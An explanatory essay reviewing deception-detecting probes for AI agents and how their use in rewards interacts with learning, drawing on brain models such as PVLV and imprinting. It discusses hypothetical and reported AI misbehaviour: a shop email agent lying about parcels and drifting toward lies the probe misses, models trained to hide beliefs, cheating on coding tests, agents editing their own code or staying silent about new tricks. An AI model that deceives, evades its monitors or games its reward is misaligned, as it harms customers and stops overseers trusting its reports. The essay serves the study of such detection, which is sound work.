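The shop example gives a rough way to judge such numbers. If the probe either fires or doesn't, and each firing subtracts 8 points from the reward, honesty yields more reward on average when the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than 37.5 percentage points. A probe with 73.2 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms is well above that threshold, with a difference of 72.2 points.

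A small change in the threshold can reverse the result. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. At 2 per cent false alarms it detected 56.8 per cent of the cases, but at 1 per cent it detected only 18.9 per cent. With λ at 8, the looser threshold would make honesty pay and the stricter one would not. (The comparison is approximate, because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and hits per task.)

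A bigger weakness is that the detector transfers poorly to new kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues applied the Apollo design to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, which is more than anyone could count on in practice.

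Yet on nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it. The model's activity evidently differs between deceptive and honest replies in nearly every setting, but the difference doesn't take the same form across settings, or at least these probes don't detect a shared form.

Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) shows the same weakness on a larger scale, with 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on paired instructions do little better than chance on most of these datasets at the usual 1 per cent threshold. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though they have been shown to know them. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on this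 dataset, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

In that dataset, a lie and an honest reply can be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," which is a lie only if the model does know. Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect directly whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed every question with the same denials, and measured how the model's average activity differed between the two groups. The detector distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. When they set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

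*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes' near-perfect scores collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles the probe had not encountered, but the probes still failed to transfer between subject areas. The shop could train its probe on both formal and chatty emails, but it shouldn't assume that a probe trained on emails about delivery dates will recognise a lie about a faulty kettle.

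A probe can also learn the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probe designs on language models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most designs ranked the characters' falsehoods well below an ordinary assistant's true answers. But the assistant and the characters had different instructions, and a probe could have been responding to that difference. When the researchers put both the true and false answers after the same character's instructions, the Apollo probe's score on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

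To find out why, they asked the model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. Almost every earlier probe rated the wrong answer as more truthful, and the one exception had its scores inverted on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to associate honesty with following instructions. If the shop's manager told the agent to assure every customer that her parcel had left, even when it hadn't, a probe like this might score the lie as honest and the truth as a lie. The reward would then train the agent to obey.

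Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this fault by adding training examples in which the model is instructed to give a false answer. Their probe scored 0.976 on the test where the Apollo probe scored 0.438. They expect that other confusions remain undiscovered, which seems likely, since researchers can only remove the ones they have thought of.

In all these experiments except parts of Liars' Bench, instructions or circumstances in the prompt led the model to say something false. An agent that learned to deceive because deception increased its reward would be more like a model that lies because of its training. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared lies that came from prompts with lies that came from training. They tested four kinds of detector on prompted lies from 31 models and found that detection improved as models became more capable. They then trained 13 models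 to hide something. One of these models treats every user as a woman, using feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the proportion of honest replies the detector correctly passes. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the shop's example, this difference has to exceed 0.375.

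| Detector | Lies from prompts | Lies from training | Hits minus false alarms, lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Probe read while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

None of the three detectors passes. With the second probe, the shop could make honesty the better-rewarded choice by raising λ above 10. With the first, λ would have to exceed 75, and a single false alarm would then subtract more than ten times the reward for an honest reply. A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the suspect's written reasoning, reached 0.82. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that lie detectors may help as one auditing tool among several, but cannot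 yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Who decides which replies are lies

A probe learns whatever distinction the labels draw. Statements about parcels are easy to label, because the shipping database records whether a parcel has left and the programmers can check that the agent read the entry. To label most other statements, researchers have to infer what the model believes.

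Researchers usually infer that a model is lying by checking its answers for consistency. In its work with Liars' Bench, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement that it otherwise gets right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that such inferences are often unreliable. They are mainly interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

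A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without aiming to deceive them. Smith and colleagues compare this behaviour to animal reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead. A detector trained on reflexes might miss deliberate plans to deceive, because the two may have little in common inside the network.

Role-play raises another doubt. One widely used test casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie surrounded by descriptions of its own rigid posture and expressionless face. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

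Instructions can also alter what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept saying so under most questioning. Its claim to be Qwen would count as a lie if judged by what Gemini ordinarily says about itself, but it may have been sincere within that conversation.

Errors in the official answers are another problem. Cooney and colleagues checked the hazardous-science questions behind one of the Liars' Bench datasets, using a language model that doesn't refuse such material. It flagged 20 per cent of the official answers as incorrect, and spot checks by hand suggested the true figure was similar. Some of the "lies" in that dataset may therefore have been correct answers.

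When evidence about a model's beliefs can't settle whether a statement is a lie, whoever writes the labels has to choose a rule. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe it. They defend this rule on safety grounds, because a user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. An agent trained on those labels would be penalized for writing a flat-earther's dialogue in a novel. Labels that counted only strategic falsehoods as lies would exempt the dialogue, but might also exempt a chatbot that flatters people out of habit. Each rule would produce a different aversion, and programmers would have to make similar decisions about poker bluffs and lies told out of kindness.

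Cooney and colleagues point out that labelling lies is also circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so the labelled examples include only lies that some method can already catch.

An agent's actions may provide better evidence than its words. If the email agent tells a customer that her parcel has left and then books a courier to collect it, its behaviour contradicts its statement. For this reason, Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that act in the world, though they warn that apparent deception in such agents can have many other explanations.

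### Training on what the probe reads

Even a probe trained with perfect labels might stop working once it is used as a training target. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, objected that penalising detected bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". His main concern was that developers would lose their means of inspection. If they train on a probe's readings and the readings then look clean, they can't tell whether the model has become honest or the probe has stopped working.

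In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Byrnes agreed with both of them about today's language models but made an exception for brains. In his model, people's rewards already respond to their thoughts, so evolution has apparently been training people on readings of their internal states.

His explanation is that brains store beliefs and desires in different places and update them in different ways. A person can expect rain without wanting it, or want sunshine without expecting it. As a simplified model, he suggests treating desire as a weighted sum of the features of a thought:

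V = v·h

The features h come from the world-model, and the weights v belong to the value function. Prediction errors change how the world-model produces h, while reward changes only v.

Suppose the email agent considers the false reply and the probe gives it a score of 0.9. The reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, well below the 7 for an honest reply, so the agent learns to rate false replies lower. This update doesn't change the agent's knowledge that the parcel is still in the warehouse. If its world-model lost track of such facts, it would mispredict when parcels arrive, and predictive learning would correct the errors. The penalty therefore doesn't directly train the agent to change the representation that the probe reads.

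On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction covering the case where the world-model already contains two deceptive plans, one that the probe recognises and one that it doesn't. Predictive learning gives the agent no reason to invent the second plan, but if the agent happens to carry it out, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. In the shop example, a deceptive plan with a score of 0.1 earns 9.2, more than honesty and far more than the plan that the probe recognised. Byrnes also acknowledges that the agent might reach the undetected plan gradually, if plans partway there earned slightly more.

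The correction weakens his defence considerably. The separation protects the agent's beliefs, but its choices still drift towards whatever the probe misses. His own example of a reading that people learn to avoid is compassion, which they can escape by looking away. He still thinks the approach is less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, because reward cannot directly rewrite the agent's beliefs, but he says he is open to the possibility that it isn't viable at all.

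Language models are harder to divide because the same parameters that let a model predict what a liar would write also produce its own replies, and training on reward can change any of them. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which restricts an update to selected parameters, so that penalties from a probe would change only the parameters responsible for desires. But the reader conceded that such parameters might not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. A second reader doubted that even brains have such a system for anything as complicated as caring about another mind.

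However, the contrast with language models may be less sharp than Byrnes's first version implied. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, discusses a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues about the methods commonly used to train language models on reward. These methods make a reply more or less likely according to its reward. They treat the probe's score as a plain number and never calculate how a change in the network's activity would lower it. Direct pressure to fool the probe arises only if developers include the score in the calculation that adjusts the network. Otherwise, only the indirect pressure described in Byrnes's correction remains, which favours any behaviour that the probe misses.

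The harm from this indirect pressure seems to depend on whether honesty can earn reward. The review describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which honest output earned nothing and models were rewarded specifically for harmful output that a probe failed to flag. The models learned to produce such output. Taufeeque and colleagues used a programming task that a model could complete honestly or by cheating. When the penalty was large and a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, training usually produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat. With smaller penalties, some models went on cheating in ways that the probe missed. These results roughly match the arithmetic in the shop example, where a smaller difference in scores is enough to favour honesty when λ is larger.

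Rewards based on probes have also had some practical success. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues used probes to train a language model to withdraw or correct invented claims. The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer of them, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself becoming less inclined to invent things. The other 48 came from corrections made while the model was writing, which need the probes to keep running. Invented claims are also easier to reduce than lies, because the model loses little by admitting that it doesn't know.

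The review's main practical advice is to keep some measures of honesty out of training and to make sure they don't share the weaknesses of the probe in the reward. Developers can hold back probes trained on other data or other layers. This restores part of what Mowshowitz feared losing, but developers would have to check whether the held-back probes fail on different lies than the probe in the reward does, and researchers are still working out how to measure this.

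### Giving a concept its value directly

Engineers could also edit the value function instead of the reward. Byrnes calls a version of this his "plan for mediocre alignment". If V = v·h, and u is the direction in h that represents deception, engineers can replace v with v − ku, where k sets the strength of the aversion. Suppose a false reply has a value of 10 and activates u at 0.9, while an honest reply has a value of 7 and doesn't activate it. At k = 5, the false reply's value drops to 5.5, so the agent prefers the honest reply.

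Editing the value function takes effect at once, so the agent would dislike its first deceptive plan. This matters if a single lie could do serious damage. With the probe in the reward instead, an agent that starts by rating the false reply at 10 has to learn to lower that rating towards 2.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would need six penalties before the rating fell below 7.

The engineers also need only enough clearly labelled examples to find the agent's concept of deception. The concept's boundaries come from everything the agent has learned about deception, including how people talk about bluffs and white lies. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the agent's understanding over the labellers' rules.

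In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a related design in which an AI rates each plan by how well it matches chosen concepts. His example combines "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" with "the humans will remain in control". The second concept applies throughout the plan. An AI that cared only about humans ending up in control could overpower them now and hand power back later. The shop's engineers would also have to choose between a concept that covers the whole plan and one that covers only its outcome. An agent that wanted customers to end up with true beliefs could falsely tell a customer that her parcel had left and correct the statement after she had paid, which an agent averse to misleading her at any point could not do.

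Direct editing doesn't remove blind spots, because a deceptive plan that barely activates the concept keeps nearly its full value of 10. The unchanged reward would also continue to reinforce successful lies, so ordinary learning could raise the value of the other deceptive plans again.

It also assumes that deception corresponds to a single direction that engineers can edit. Kumar found that a single direction in a model's activity separated deceptive from honest text with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more directions recovered the signal. Natarajan and colleagues likewise found that the best probes varied with the kind of deception. Language models may lack a unified concept of deception that a brain-like AGI would have. But if language models are a fair guide, editing one direction would make the agent averse to some kinds of lie and leave it indifferent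 to the rest.

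## Keeping the aversion in place while the system learns

The shop's email agent keeps learning after the engineers connect a deception-detecting probe to its reward. Its world-model changes over a year as it deals with new products, couriers and customers. The engineers have to decide whether the probe should keep learning too.

Suppose the predictor that detects lies keeps learning, by the same rule as the girl's spider predictor. Its alarm at a lie starts with a strength of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Whenever the agent lies and no label or penalty follows, the rule treats 0 as the correct answer, and the alarm loses a tenth of its remaining strength. After seven such lies, less than half of the original strength is left, and after twenty, 0.9²⁰ or about 12 per cent is left.

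Freezing the detector by setting its learning rate to zero prevents this. But a frozen detector works only while the direction that represents deception stays the same. A linear probe's signal is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the direction that represents deception. If the two start out aligned and further learning rotates the concept's direction by 60 degrees, the signal halves, because cos 60° is 0.5.

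The effect on the agent's choices can be abrupt. As before, let a deceptive plan earn 10, an honest plan 7, and the penalty weight λ be 8. Suppose that deception at first adds 4 to the probe's total and that the constant b is −2. The honest plan then scores 0.12 and is worth 6.05 throughout, while the deceptive plan gains value as the concept turns:

| Angle | Signal left | Probe's score | Value of the deceptive plan |
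|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.88 | 2.95 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.81 | 3.50 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 65° | 42% | 0.42 | 6.61 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.12 | 9.05 |

At 60 degrees honesty is still barely the better choice. Five degrees later it isn't.

### Changing representations

Neural activity in animals does change in this way. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Sarah Ohashi, Richard Axel and Andrew Fink published recordings from the mouse piriform cortex, which processes smells. They followed individual neurons for weeks while presenting the same smells. On any given day, a linear classifier, the same kind of readout as a probe, could tell the smells apart, but a classifier fitted on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days. Pairing a smell with a shock did not stabilise the neurons' responses to it. Presenting a smell every day slowed the change, which sped up again when the daily presentations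 stopped.

Other parts of the cortex may be easier to read over long periods. In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that made the same reaching movements for up to two years. Fixed decoders that read the recorded neurons directly became much worse, partly because the electrodes picked up different neurons over time. But the main patterns of activity across the population stayed stable, and the researchers could still decode the movements from them. The same year, Michael Rule and colleagues found that drift in the parietal cortex of mice also degraded a fixed readout, but calculated that small, continual adjustments would be enough to compensate.

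Further training can change representations in language models too. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. They reported that the models' representations drifted during reinforcement learning, and that the deception detector then no longer caught some of the cheating. This happened whether or not the detector's score was part of the reward, so at least on this kind of task, a detector can fail without any pressure to evade it.

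An earlier result was more encouraging. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into simpler features, on three language models. They then applied them to versions of the same models that had been further trained as chatbots. The autoencoders transferred well for two of the models and failed for the third. Updating one of the autoencoders on 5 million tokens made it about as good as a new one trained on 800 million. Ordinary further training therefore sometimes changes representations only a little, and refitting can take little data. A brain-like AGI that learned new sciences over several years might change much more than a language model does when it is trained as a chatbot.

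### Why avoidance can outlast punishment

Animals can keep avoiding something long after the punishment has stopped. In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne described dogs that had learned to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a strong shock. After the researchers switched off the shocks, the dogs kept jumping at the signal for 200 trials, often faster than before. This is puzzling because each time a dog jumps successfully, it experiences the signal without a shock. At a learning rate of 0.1, twenty such jumps should have removed most of the fear.

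In 1947 the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed that avoidance involves two kinds of learning. The animal learns to fear the signal, and then the relief of escaping the signal rewards whatever it did to escape. This explains how avoidance begins, but the fear should still fade once the shocks stop, and the relief should fade with it. Kamin and two colleagues tested for this in 1963 by measuring how much a warning signal disrupted rats' lever-pressing for food. Rats that had avoided a shock 27 times in a row were less afraid than rats that had avoided it nine times, but they still avoided it reliably, so avoidance doesn't need much fear to continue.

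Seligman and James Johnston suggested in 1973 that the animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Since it always jumps, it never finds out that staying has become safe. A 2009 experiment by Peter Lovibond and colleagues supports this. They taught people to press a button that prevented a shock. Those who still had the button during extinction continued to expect the shock when the researchers later took the button away. Therapists who treat phobias often prevent avoidance for this reason.

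An agent that never lied would, like the dogs, never experience a lie going unpunished, so nothing would raise its low rating of lying. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a deliberate version of this. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his brain has never learned that smoking is rewarding.

The protection lasts only while the avoidance is nearly complete, but agents that learn by trial and error sometimes try actions they rate poorly. An undiscovered lie can also bring a reward, such as a sale, whereas nothing followed the dogs' signal. Suppose the agent's detector has stopped working, and the agent still rates a lie at 3 and an honest reply at 7. If each lie brings a reward of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the agent will rate lying above honesty after nine undiscovered lies.

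### Fixed and learned signals in PVLV

PVLV ("primary value, learned value") is a computer model of how dopamine neurons respond as an animal learns what a cue predicts. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) developed it as an alternative to the textbook prediction-error model. Byrnes counts the lead author, Randall O'Reilly, as a likely supporter of learning from scratch. PVLV covers Pavlovian learning, in which the outcome arrives whatever the animal does. For example, if a tone regularly precedes juice, dopamine neurons at first fire a burst when the juice arrives, and later when the tone sounds instead.

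In the textbook model, the prediction error moves back in time from the juice to the tone. PVLV instead uses four signals:

| Signal | Fixed or learned | Role | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary value, excitatory | Fixed | Registers the juice | Lateral hypothalamus |
| Primary value, inhibitory | Learned | Predicts the juice and cancels the burst it would cause | Ventral striatum |
| Learned value, excitatory | Learned | Produces a burst at the tone | Central amygdala |
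| Learned value, inhibitory | Learned slowly | Reduces the burst at a familiar tone | Ventral striatum |

This fits Byrnes's division of the brain fairly well, with the fixed signal in the hypothalamus and the learned ones in the amygdala and striatum. The tone's value changes by a rule much like the girl's, with one addition:

Δw = ε(PVₑ − LVₑ)x, if a reward is present or expected; otherwise Δw = 0

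Here PVₑ is the fixed signal for the juice, LVₑ is the value the tone has acquired, x is the input from the tone, and ε is the learning rate. The condition acts as a gate on learning. The juice has not yet arrived when the tone begins, so without the gate the rule would lower LVₑ at each tone and undo what the animal had learned.

The gate also determines how much of a learned reaction survives extinction. When the juice stops, the animal still expects it for a while, so the gate stays open and the tone's value falls. The expectation falls too, and once it drops below a threshold, the gate closes and the tone keeps its remaining value. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the tone's value must therefore change slightly faster than the expectation, or some of the response will remain.

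They wanted to avoid that because their model had to reproduce extinction, but an engineer might want it. Suppose the shop's agent learned its aversion to lying from complaints, through a version of this rule for punishments. The aversion and the expectation of a complaint both start at 1, and the gate closes when the expectation drops below 0.2. If each undiscovered lie reduces the expectation by 30 per cent and the aversion by 10 per cent, the gate closes after five lies, with the aversion at 0.59. If the two rates are swapped, the gate closes after sixteen lies, with the aversion below 0.01.

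But a mistaken aversion would be just as durable. If the agent had wrongly learned to dislike apologies, 59 per cent of that dislike would also remain until a new complaint, or a renewed expectation of one, reopened the gate.

The 2007 simulations reproduced learning, extinction and blocking, in which a new cue gains little value if an older cue already predicts the reward. They also worked when the delay between cue and reward varied, which causes difficulties for the textbook model.

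*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) extended PVLV with pathways for punishment and with units that learn when an expected outcome will not arrive. In this version, extinction mostly adds a new association that counteracts the old one. The design draws on a 2008 study by Cyril Herry and colleagues, who found separate neurons in the amygdala that became more active as a learned fear faded. Mollick and colleagues also cite evidence that many amygdala neurons keep representing the same reward or punishment throughout adulthood, while the cues that activate them can change quickly. If so, the brain can attach new cues to these stable representations even as other representations drift.

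The extended model reproduces an effect called renewal. If an animal learns a reaction in one cage and loses it in another, the reaction returns in the first cage, and often in a third that the animal has never seen. The model does this because information about the surroundings reaches only the units that learn extinction, a deliberate simplification by Mollick and colleagues. An agent built this way might learn that lies about untracked parcels go unpunished, and store this as an exception for that setting. Its aversion to lying would return when it moved to another job, but it could still lie in the original setting, where nobody can check.

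Some learned dislikes hardly fade. When a cue signals that a reward an animal expects won't come, the cue acquires a negative value and keeps it even when it later appears alone. In the PVLV model, this happens because the cue alone creates no expectation of reward, so the absence of reward produces almost no error. Engineers could try to create an aversion to lying in the same way, by withholding expected rewards after lies. The aversion might survive long periods in which lying had no consequences, but not periods in which lying led to rewards such as sales.

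Punishment works differently from reward in the model. Dopamine neurons eventually stop firing a burst for a fully expected reward, but in monkeys they still paused for a fully expected puff of air to the eye, even after long training. Mollick and colleagues therefore limited how far expectation can cancel a punishment, so that a predictable punishment keeps driving learning. When an expected punishment does not come, dopamine neurons may fire a small burst of relief, and in the simulation this gave a safety signal a slightly positive value.

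Relief of this kind could reward the dogs' jumps, much as Mowrer supposed. But Mollick and colleagues don't know whether the burst is strong enough to do this, and they list avoidance as an open question. All twelve of their simulations are Pavlovian, so the simulated animals could not prevent a punishment. PVLV may help explain why a learned reaction persists when no punishment follows, but it doesn't yet explain why the dogs kept jumping.

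### Detectors that learn once

Goslings seem to solve a similar problem with a detector that learns briefly and then stops. In filial imprinting, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is nearly always the mother, but it can also be a boot or a box.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this might work. A crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains a predictor on whatever the gosling is looking at. After the critical period, the Steering Subsystem sends the predictor an error signal of zero for the rest of the bird's life. Innate circuits can still use the predictor's output to reward the gosling for staying close to its mother. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and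 says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

Such a detector cannot correct its mistakes. A gosling that saw a boot at the wrong time would keep following it even though the boot never led it to food. Real imprinting may be less rigid. In 1988 Johan Bolhuis and Hanneke Trooster found that chicks imprinted on a red box could later come to prefer a stuffed hen, while a preference for the hen was more stable. Even a permanent freeze would work fairly well for a gosling, because its mother's appearance changes little and she matters most for a few months.

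Deception keeps taking new forms, so it is hard to choose the right moment to freeze a detector for it. If the engineers froze it early, the agent's concept of lying might cover only flatly false statements, and the aversion would not extend to half-truths the agent learned about later. If they waited, the agent would have more time to discover that some lies benefit it.

Byrnes's sketch of toddlers' fear of strangers illustrates the value of continued learning. An innate circuit frightens the child when an unfamiliar adult comes close. If the adult stays and plays, the circuit detects that the child has been frightened for some time without coming to harm, and it reduces the fear. The child's predictor then learns that this adult is safe. A frozen predictor could leave the child permanently afraid of an uncle she met once as a baby. But the same rule would wrongly teach the system that an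 undiscovered lie was safe, because a lie can be harmful even when the system suffers no bad consequences.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes describes the choice between learning and freezing more generally. As an agent gains experience, learning "sculpts" its desires to fit its reward function more and more closely. Over-sculpting means the desires fit a flawed reward function so well that the agent exploits its errors. For example, if the reward depends on people's approval, a capable agent might kidnap their families to force their approval. Under-sculpting means the updates stop, and the agent has to apply its existing desires to situations they weren't learned in.

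Early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting, ends training before the model begins to fit random errors in its data. Byrnes doubts this would help here, because it assumes the agent learns the intended desire first. "Don't be misleading" is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the agent to learn the second desire first, because a lie that somebody notices leads directly to visible annoyance. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

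He is more hopeful about stopping updates selectively. In his account of compassion, the predictor that responds to the thought of an absent friend learns only when a person is within sight or hearing. Someone could therefore profit repeatedly at an absent friend's expense without losing the compassion that makes doing so unpleasant. *Reward Function Design* adds that upstream generalisation is itself a way to under-sculpt desires, because the agent ends up pursuing a loose mixture of things that resemble the original reward.

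Selective learning can also preserve errors. In 2021 the writer Scott Alexander used the term "trapped priors" for beliefs so strong that contrary experience fails to change them. If just thinking about a spider alarms someone, meeting a harmless one alarms them more instead of teaching them that it is safe. Byrnes thinks such a fear might survive thousands of encounters and go away only with carefully designed exposure therapy.

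Even an aversion that starts out correct can fail as the world changes. Suppose the shop's agent discovers that printing a shipping label early makes the courier's website list the parcel as "on its way". Customers then stop asking about delays, without the agent writing anything false. This resembles deception in some ways and ordinary paperwork in others. Byrnes calls the problem of applying a concept to such cases "concept extrapolation". He compares a motivation built on a learned concept to a building on shifting sand, because the associations that make up the concept change as the agent learns.

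A person unsure about the labels could imagine the customer's reaction, or a friend's opinion of the trick, and notice how each thought felt. An agent with only an installed aversion has no such feelings to consult. Byrnes suggests it might form an arbitrary preference, or come to dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept of deception with new ones that carry no value, and become indifferent.

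He thinks people underestimate this problem because many of the concepts they want an AI to value, such as "human flourishing", partly mean "good". People asking whether some strange future counts as flourishing are also asking whether they approve of it, so the concept seems to extend reliably to new situations. "Deceptive" also partly expresses disapproval. People may call an omission tactful if they approve of it and deceptive if they don't, and an AI without their moral reactions might not draw the line in the same place.

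One reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about unusual moral cases, using what they learned from human writing and later training. The reader also thought that much of morality comes from culture, since for most of history people felt little compassion for slaves they saw every day. Byrnes partly anticipates the first point in his post, where he argues that the strange cases people put to language models are not really new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

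The reader's argument seems stronger for deception than for flourishing. People have written about misleading labels and technically true statements for centuries, so many new tricks will have precedents. Byrnes expects failures of extrapolation to be blatant but admits this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument".

Competing desires could also weaken an aversion even if its meaning stayed the same. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses the possibility that an agent's desires for future results will eventually override motives such as honesty. An agent able to edit its own code might weaken those motives directly, for example by changing its learning rates. It could also use that ability to protect its honesty, so the outcome would depend on which desires were stronger when it gained access to its code.

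### Judging a new kind of deception

Engineers could counter drift by retraining the probe each month, running the old labelled replies through the agent's changed network and fitting new weights. If the concept's direction turned by 5 degrees between refits, the probe would lose at most 0.4 per cent of its signal. With changes that small, the old probe could even supply the labels for the new one. In 2022 Rule and Timothy O'Leary showed in simulations that neurons could follow a slowly drifting representation in a similar way, without an outside teacher. But a probe trained on the previous probe's labels would also learn its mistakes.

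After every refit, the engineers must also check that the probe has found the right concept. In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes asks how anyone would know that some activity represents human flourishing and not a person saying the words "human flourishing". The engineers could test a deception probe for the equivalent mistake by showing the system an honest email that describes someone else's lie, which should not activate the probe.

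None of the old labeled examples covers the trick with early shipping labels, so whether a retrained probe flags it depends on how closely the network's activity during the trick resembles its activity during older lies. This is a weak basis for judgment, because the probes tested so far transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

Selective freezing would let the detector learn only when it had reliable evidence about whether a reply was deceptive. The shop could, for example, allow updates only when the shipping database settled the question. Twenty undiscovered lies would then leave the alarm at full strength instead of reducing it to 12 per cent. But the database would accurately record the early labels as "label printed", which neither confirms nor rules out deception, so the frozen detector would have to judge the trick using what it had learned before anyone thought of it.

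This method also doesn't prevent drift in the world-model. Freezing the whole world-model would do so, but Byrnes rules it out because an AGI has to keep learning about the world to achieve anything important. The engineers could freeze only the layers that the probe reads, but the agent's understanding of deception would then become outdated.

Fresh training labels bring in new human judgment. A reviewer could look at the early shipping labels, decide that they mislead customers and add them to the training data. Whether this happens depends on how the shop chooses cases to review. If it relies on complaints, the agent will again learn to avoid getting caught. If reviewers look only at replies the probe has flagged, they will never see the ones it misses.

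A random sample avoids both problems. If one case in 200 involves the trick, a sample of 1,000 has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one such case. The reviewers would still have to recognise it, and for that they would need a record of the agent's actions as well as the emails, which contain nothing false. If they mistakenly labelled the examples honest, retraining would teach the probe to ignore the trick, which could be worse than having no labels for it.

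The agent may understand a new trick better than any reviewer. Byrnes expects capable agents to resist changes to their desires by default, so an agent that disliked misleading people might report doubtful cases to keep its aversion accurate. An agent that disliked only getting caught would have a reason to stay silent about them. Reviewers could not tell the two agents apart by testing them on tricks that reviewers already knew how to detect, because both agents would avoid those.
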